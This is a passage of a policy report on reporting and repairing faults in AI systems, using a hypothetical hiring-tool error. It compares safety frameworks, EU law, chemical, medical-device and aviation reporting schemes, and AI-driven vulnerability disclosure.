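| G42 | 25% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI | 10% each | 10% each |
| Anthropic | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon, NVIDIA, xAI | 10% each | 0% each |
| Magic, Naver | 0% each | 0% each |

A company's overall score is a poor guide to these results, because the two criteria together make up only 1.25 per cent of it. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, but did worse on these two criteria than several companies that ranked below it.

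An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework listed misuse incidents and further test results among the things its monitoring would draw on. The next version replaced the list with the general term "post-market monitoring".

Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies promise in their frameworks, so a company may do more or less than its score suggests. The frameworks concern catastrophic risks, so a low score doesn't mean that a company ignores ordinary complaints. SaferAI, which carried out the evaluation, had also helped write G42's framework.

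The scores predate the frameworks that Anthropic, Meta and xAI issued in 2026. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, lists feedback from "downstream providers", such as the software firm, among the ways xAI may learn of critical incidents. xAI promises to investigate the causes and effects of these incidents, but most of the later steps are optional. It "may" evaluate the model again after a serious incident, shut a system down or review what went wrong. The new framework would probably score higher than the old one, though this optional wording would limit the gain.

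Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* says the company's experts draw on user feedback, serious incidents and near misses when working out how a model could lead to a disaster. Meta also promises to update its published risk report promptly if a major incident materially changes its assessment.

However, Meta adds a new risk to the framework only if the outcome is plausible and catastrophic, would not be possible without general-purpose AI, and would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The retailer's missing diplomas would fail at least two of these conditions, since the harm is not catastrophic and recruiters overlooked good applicants long before AI. Meta leaves other harms to processes outside the framework. This is a reasonable way to keep a framework for catastrophes manageable, but it means an employer's report could reach the right engineers and never reach the people who assess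 the model's risks.

One remedy would be for developers to handle all widespread faults, even ordinary ones, the way the EU's Code of Practice tells them to handle systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code requires developers to assign four responsibilities for these risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Under this approach, one manager would be responsible for the diploma fault until it was fixed, and someone who doesn't work for that manager would check the fix.

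### Repair plans and shared lessons

GovAI wants regulators to require developers to make plans for fixing failures. It also recommends following up to make sure developers carry out the changes, and sharing the lessons across the industry. GovAI notes that the EU's reporting rules don't currently require developers to share lessons routinely. Its brief also asks lawmakers to specify which data developers must preserve, because investigators may be unable to establish the cause of a failure without it.

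A plan is useful only if somebody could tell that it had failed. "We will improve our summaries" is too vague to test. The AI company could promise that by 17 November the model will leave out the diploma in no more than 2 of 50 runs on the reported CVs, with a similar result on new CVs. A regulator or the software firm could then repeat the test.

Follow-up matters because a fault that the developer repaired in one version of its model may return in the next, which starts from different training. The developer can guard against this by adding the reported CVs to the tests it runs on every new version.

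A company that shares lessons reveals its mistakes to competitors, and perhaps something about its methods, and it may give its own customers a reason to leave. It has the most to lose if it is the only one sharing, which is a good argument for making every company share. For security faults, developers could share the type of weakness and a way to test for it without publishing a working attack.

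A rule requiring formal plans should cover only serious incidents and faults that affect many customers, because plans for every small fault would take up time that engineers could spend on repairs. Even without such a rule, the retailer's contract can require the software firm to explain the cause of a fault, describe the change and supply the test results.

### How the retailer checks the repair

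Suppose the software firm writes on Monday 30 October that it has repaired the tool. The retailer should ask whether the firm changed the instructions, the model or both, and note the new version numbers, so that it knows what it is testing.

The retailer then reruns the failed cases, which are the 12 CVs on which the new version made serious errors and the five fictitious ones. Each should go through the tool several times. If diplomas are still missing, the retailer can stop there and send the results back. If none are missing, that is only weak evidence that the fix works, because the firm may have adjusted its instructions to fit the fictitious CVs.

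The retailer therefore needs new cases, drawn at random from applicants with foreign work histories. It needs 299 of them without a serious error, by the same calculation as for the launch test, because 299 is the smallest *n* for which 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> is no more than 0.05. Reading them takes about 15 hours, but recruiters already do much of this work while the tool is off, because they read every CV in full. They can note the relevant qualifications as they read, and a colleague can compare these notes with the repaired tool's summaries.

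A clean result is a demanding standard, though. The old version made serious errors in about 1 per cent of these applications, so a repair that only restored that rate would have a 5 per cent chance of passing. Before testing, the retailer has to decide whether it wants the old performance back or something better. If the old performance was good enough, the retailer should run the repaired and old versions on the same CVs and compare the results.

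Even a very good tool can fail the check by bad luck. The retailer can reduce that risk by checking 473 applications and allowing one serious error, which gives the same 95 per cent confidence.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of passing with none in 299 | Chance of passing with at most one in 473 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (not repaired) | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% |
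| 0.1% | 74% | 92% |

The larger test takes nearly nine hours longer. The retailer must choose between the two tests before it starts. If it checks 299 and then extends the test to 473 if it finds one error, a tool with an error rate of 1 per cent has almost an 8 per cent chance of passing, instead of 5 per cent.

The retailer should also check whether the fix has caused new errors for other applicants. An instruction to include every diploma could make the model drop forklift licences, which would hurt warehouse workers who have never worked abroad. It could also make the model invent diplomas. A second random sample, drawn from applicants without foreign work histories, would show whether this had happened to them. The retailer should also repeat its test with pairs of CVs that differ only in the diploma's country, because the model could still score applicants unfairly when its summaries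 are complete.

If the tool passes, the retailer can resume using it after telling the authority what has changed and how it tested the repair. For the first month, the retailer should check more applications than usual.

If the summaries pass but the scores don't, the retailer could use only the summaries. It could also keep the tool for most applicants and have recruiters read the full CVs of people with foreign work histories. Reading takes longer, though, and the interview places could be gone before a recruiter reached these applicants, so the retailer would have to hold all interview decisions until both groups had been assessed.

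Leaving the supplier makes sense if the firm can't explain the cause, or if the same fault returns after a second repair. Switching in November would be disruptive, because a replacement tool would need its own full launch test and recruiters would have no tool in the meantime.

The tool has already harmed some applicants. Whatever the retailer decides to do with it, recruiters should reread the applications they have rejected since the September update, starting with those from the 30 qualified applicants they know about, while some of the Christmas jobs are still open.

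## What user reporting has achieved in medicine, aviation, chemicals and software

Other industries have collected reports from users for decades, and their record suggests that a legal duty to report is rarely enough on its own. Health workers leave most side effects of drugs unreported. NASA receives about 100,000 reports a year from pilots and other aviation workers, who don't have to report their mistakes to it but can escape a penalty if they do. Volunteers maintain many software programs, and they now receive reports of security holes much faster than they can fix them.

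### Chemicals: a duty to tell the supplier

REACH, the EU's main regulation on chemicals, is the closest legal precedent for the screening case. It requires companies that use a chemical to pass new information about its hazards up the supply chain and to assess any use that the supplier's assessment doesn't cover.

When a furniture maker buys varnish, the seller provides a safety data sheet that lists the hazards and the recommended protection. For many hazardous chemicals, the sheet also includes "exposure scenarios", which describe the conditions under which a use is safe.

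If the varnish gives workers a rash that the sheet doesn't mention, Article 34 requires the furniture maker to tell the seller. The seller has to tell its own supplier, and so on up the chain. ECHA's *Guidance for downstream users* (2014), from the EU's chemicals agency, explains that a company reports to its immediate supplier even if another company registered the substance, so the furniture maker doesn't need to know who made the chemical. The AI Act doesn't require companies to pass reports up the chain in this way, so the retailer's report can stop at the software firm.

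Information counts as new if the supplier hasn't provided it, it isn't public, good evidence supports it and it could affect how companies manage the risk. Users must also report protective measures that seem wrong, including ones that are too strict. But Article 34 sets no deadline for these reports, and they don't go to the agency. The supplier should review its assessment, but may decide that its advice was right or that a new assessment would be too much work.

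The second duty applies if the furniture maker wants to spray a varnish that the supplier assessed only for brushing. Under Article 37(4), reproduced on reachonline.eu, the maker must write its own chemical safety report unless it is exempt, for example because it uses less than a tonne a year. It can avoid writing the report by persuading the supplier to assess spraying, following the supplier's conditions or switching to another product.

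In the main step of the assessment, the company divides its workers' exposure by the level below which it expects no harm. If workers breathe in 20 milligrams per cubic metre and the harmless level is 50, the ratio is 0.4 and the risk is under control. At 80 milligrams, the ratio would be 1.6 and the company would need better ventilation. reachonline.eu's *Article 38* also requires the company to notify the agency before it starts or continues the use, but the company keeps the full report on its own premises.

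An AI developer could similarly publish the uses and conditions it has tested, such as summarising typed CVs in English. A retailer that receives photographed CVs would have to ask the developer for a further test or run its own. This seems fairer than requiring an assessment from every customer, because only those whose use the developer hasn't tested would have extra work. The ratio is harder to copy, since nobody has established how often a summary can leave out a diploma without causing harm.

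The best evidence on compliance comes from ECHA's *REF-5 Project Report* (2018), which covers 898 inspections in 29 countries in 2017.

| What inspectors checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Companies that had extra information for the safety data sheet | 3 of 35 had not told their supplier |
| Companies that found the recommended protection unsuitable or unnecessary | 1 of 45 had not told their supplier |
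| Suppliers that received such a message | About 5 of 44 did not respond |
| Users whose use the supplier had not covered | None of about 11 had written their own assessment |

The excellent reporting results probably overstate how well the system works. ECHA warns that the companies are not necessarily representative. Inspectors could also count only information that a company knew it had, so a furniture maker that never noticed the rashes would have passed. Employers that don't test their AI hiring tools would pass a similar inspection for the same reason.

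The duty to assess has a weaker record. Eleven companies is a tiny sample, but a score of zero is hard to dismiss. ECHA's *Overview of downstream user reports* shows that the agency received only 313 notifications from 120 companies between May 2011 and December 2013. The usual reason, given 294 times, was that the supplier knew about the use but hadn't covered it. AI developers might likewise leave unusual uses to their customers.

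Enforcement was mild. Inspectors in 2017 mostly responded to violations with spoken or written advice, and only 4 per cent of their measures were fines. ClientEarth, an environmental campaign group, argues that REACH's information requirements were too weak to ensure that information flowed along the supply chain. The inspectors found that the safety information companies passed down was often of poor quality, which partly supports this argument.

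### Medicine: most harm goes unreported

If a medical device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death, an American hospital must tell both the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 10 working days. It must report a serious injury to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who the manufacturer is. The manufacturer generally has 30 days to inform the FDA. Hospitals can choose whether to report malfunctions that hurt nobody.

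The law bars anyone from using a hospital's report as evidence in a private lawsuit unless the hospital knew that the report contained false information. Patients can still sue and rely on other evidence, such as medical records. Similar protection would suit deployers who report AI faults.

Even so, hospitals do not always file the reports they should. Starting in December 2015, the FDA inspected 17 hospitals after contaminated endoscopes had spread infections and a surgical tool had spread undetected cancers. It found that some had not reported deaths or serious injuries as the law required, and that staff often did not know the rules.

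The best-known figure on under-reporting comes from *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), which reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies compared the reports authorities received with the harm found through closer monitoring. In the median study, 94 per cent of adverse reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 per cent.

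If 94 per cent of cases go unreported, each report represents about 17 cases. At 82 per cent it represents between five and six, and at 98 per cent it represents 50. A regulator with 100 reports about a drug therefore can't tell whether the drug has harmed about 560 people or 5,000. An AI company that counts complaints about its model has the same problem.

Studies of AI medical devices suggest that users' reports contain information manufacturers could not easily find on their own. *More than Algorithms* (Lyell and colleagues, 2023) examined 266 safety events reported to the FDA involving devices that use machine learning. Most were problems with the device, often caused by poor input data. Mistakes in how people used the devices were much rarer, but about four times as likely to lead to harm. A manufacturer that tests only its algorithm would miss both the problems caused by poor data and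 the mistakes in use.

*A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (Babic et al., 2025) linked 943 reports to a set of 823 AI devices on the American market from 2010 to 2023. A few devices accounted for most of the reports. This doesn't show that the others were safe, because the reporting system was designed for events such as a broken pump, and a doctor may never notice that a scanner's software has become slightly worse at finding tumours in one group of patients. Detecting that change would require comparing many patients.

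### Aviation: protection for people who report

In December 1974, an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, pilots at another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. They told their company, but it had no way to share the warning with other airlines (NASA, 2021). The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976 to close this gap. A software firm leaves a similar gap when it fixes its own hiring tool without telling anyone else about the problem.

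Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report to the system voluntarily. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, pays for it, but NASA runs it. NASA (2021) calls itself an "independent honest-broker", separate from the regulator and the employer. NASA removes names, companies and other identifying details, and the FAA may not use a qualifying report to discipline anyone.

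Suppose a pilot climbs to 11,000 feet after misunderstanding an instruction to stop at 10,000. If the FAA learns of this from radar, it can record a violation, but it will waive the fine or licence suspension if the pilot reported the mistake to NASA. The pilot must send the report within 10 days and have no recorded violation in the previous five years, according to NASA. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

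By September 2017, the system had received over 1,485,000 reports and issued over 6,350 alerts, or about one for every 234 reports. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* (Wiles, June 2025) gives the annual volume as 100,000 reports. The alerts go to people who can correct the problem, and NASA's *Program Briefing* says the system also publishes a newsletter, *Callback*, so crews can see what others have reported. If several pilots misread the same taxiway sign, NASA can alert the airport but can't order it to replace the sign.

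*One Zero Ways to Bust an Altitude* (George, 1991) used the reports to show that pilots confused 10,000 and 11,000 feet more often than any other pair of altitudes. Over the radio, "one zero thousand" sounds much like "one one thousand". American controllers may now add "ten thousand" or "eleven thousand" for clarity. The reports support that practice, though it is hard to prove that they caused it.

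The effect on accidents is even harder to measure. The FAA said that voluntary reporting systems had been "integral" to a 94 per cent fall in the risk of a fatal accident since 1998, according to AOPA's *FAA steps up on confidential safety reporting*. But the FAA was judging its own programmes. Cockpit warning systems and training also improved in those years, so the figure can't show how much of the fall was due to reporting.

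A reporting system for AI modelled on this one would probably work best for individual employees. A recruiter could report that colleagues were rejecting people without opening their CVs, and the independent body could warn other employers without naming the company. But the recruiter would have less reason to report than a pilot, who can die from an ignored fault and knows that a report may save their licence. A recruiter faces neither risk, so to create a similar incentive, a regulator would have to offer recruiters or their employers relief from a penalty they fear.

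### Software: reports outrun repairs

People who find security holes in software usually follow a practice called coordinated disclosure. They tell the maintainers privately, give them time to fix the hole (often 90 days) and then publish the details. The private period keeps the details from attackers, and the deadline puts pressure on a company that would rather ignore the report.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act now legally requires makers of software and connected devices to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. These reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and the Act's main duties will apply from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

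One of the later duties requires a manufacturer that finds a security hole in a component to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component, and to share any repair it has written. The retailer has no such duty. The Act probably wouldn't help with missing diplomas, because they aren't a security hole. It also covers products rather than most services that run purely on a website, like the retailer's screening tool.

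AI has made security holes much easier to find, and the results show what can happen when reporting takes little effort. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its models to find flaws in important software. The project's public dashboard gave these totals for 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 37,966 |
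| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a much lower number of repairs. It cites the security company VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger and 4,866 more that maintainers had been told about. According to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), the numbers differ because the 217 include only flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report.

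The higher figure is the better measure of repairs, but it is only about 12 per cent of the flaws reported. Some of the rest are recent, and repairs take time. But VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that the ledger grew by 4,613 entries between 8 September and 2 November, while the number marked as fixed rose by only 15. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data on vulnerabilities, but its counts match the ledger.

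Checking is a bottleneck even before a report reaches the maintainers. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic said in October that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. By then, some maintainers had asked for unchecked reports. Of the 5,087 reports sent by 2 November, 3,225 went to maintainers without review by an outside firm.

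This moves the work to people who are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that had been assessed or published by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, 6 were minor and 9 were still waiting for a verdict. Anthropic gives a higher figure for real flaws, 94.2 per cent, but it covers only findings that outside firms have reviewed, and it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

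Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it receives so many. These flaws therefore no longer get the private period that coordinated disclosure is supposed to provide.

Cornelißen's own project, by contrast, checks every flaw and attaches a reproducible demonstration before contacting the maintainer. It has reported 120 flaws, and maintainers have repaired 80 per cent of them. The project is much smaller than Glasswing and supplied these figures itself, but they fit what maintainers say they need. AI developers may soon be overwhelmed with reports too, since a customer's agent could write a thousand fault reports about a model overnight. They should plan how to staff checking and repairs before they make reporting easier.

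### How the four systems compare

| System | Duty to report | Protection for the reporter | Feedback to the reporter | Power to force a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Users must tell their supplier | None under Article 34 | Suppliers usually reply | Authorities can issue orders, but a supplier may stand by its advice |
| Medical devices | Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries | Private lawsuits generally can't use the report | Often little, though many reports are public | The FDA can order a recall |
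| Aviation | None | NASA removes names, and the FAA waives some penalties | A receipt, alerts and a newsletter | None for NASA, but the FAA can act |
| Software | Manufacturers must report exploited holes in the EU | Depends on the company's policy | Usually a reply, sometimes public credit | The threat of publication, and EU authorities from December 2027 |

Aviation gets a huge number of reports without requiring any, while hospitals fail to file some reports that the law requires. This suggests that protecting people who report and making reporting easy matter at least as much as requiring it. But the evidence is suggestive at best, because the rules weren't assigned at random and pilots differ from nurses in many ways.

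For AI, the most useful rule to copy is the one requiring each company to pass reports to the next. It costs little, and the 2017 inspections suggest that companies usually follow it when they know they have something to report. Safe harbours for people who report AI faults would complement it. Neither measure will help much unless someone at the developer has time to investigate the reports.

### Are AI faults too hard to reproduce and attribute?

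A sceptic could object that these systems deal with simpler faults than those of AI models. A model's answers can vary from one run to the next and, as Ziosi and colleagues note, with the prompt and the connected tools. A report may be of little use if nobody can reproduce the fault and any of three companies might be responsible for it.

The first half of this objection is weaker than it sounds. A doctor can't rerun a patient's heart attack without the drug, yet regulators still find dangerous drugs by comparing how often heart attacks occur. An AI company can rerun a CV repeatedly if it has the prompt and the model version, though it may need many runs to see a fault. In the made-up screening case, the old version left out the diploma in 2 of 50 runs, or 4 per cent. An engineer who tried once would have a 96 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need 74 runs for a 95 per cent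 chance of seeing the fault. The new version failed in 31 of 50 runs, so four runs would be enough for the same chance.

The older systems also don't expect the reporter to know the cause. An American hospital has to report if a device *may* have contributed to a death. Under REACH, a user must pass on information that "might call into question" the supplier's protective measures. The retailer could meet a similar standard by reporting the comparison of the two versions, and leave the software firm and the AI company to work out which of them caused the fault.

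The objection is stronger for forced repairs. Sodium hydroxide, the chemical inspectors checked most often in 2017, is the same in every factory and from year to year, whereas a model may behave differently under each firm's instructions, and its developer may withdraw it within months. The faulty version may no longer exist by the time a regulator finds the cause. Developers should therefore keep withdrawn versions available to investigators for a fixed period, perhaps a year.

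A regulator should also be able to act before it has proved the cause. It could order the AI company and the software firm to run the reported cases and publish the results within, say, 30 days, and order a repair only once those results show whose part of the tool is at fault.
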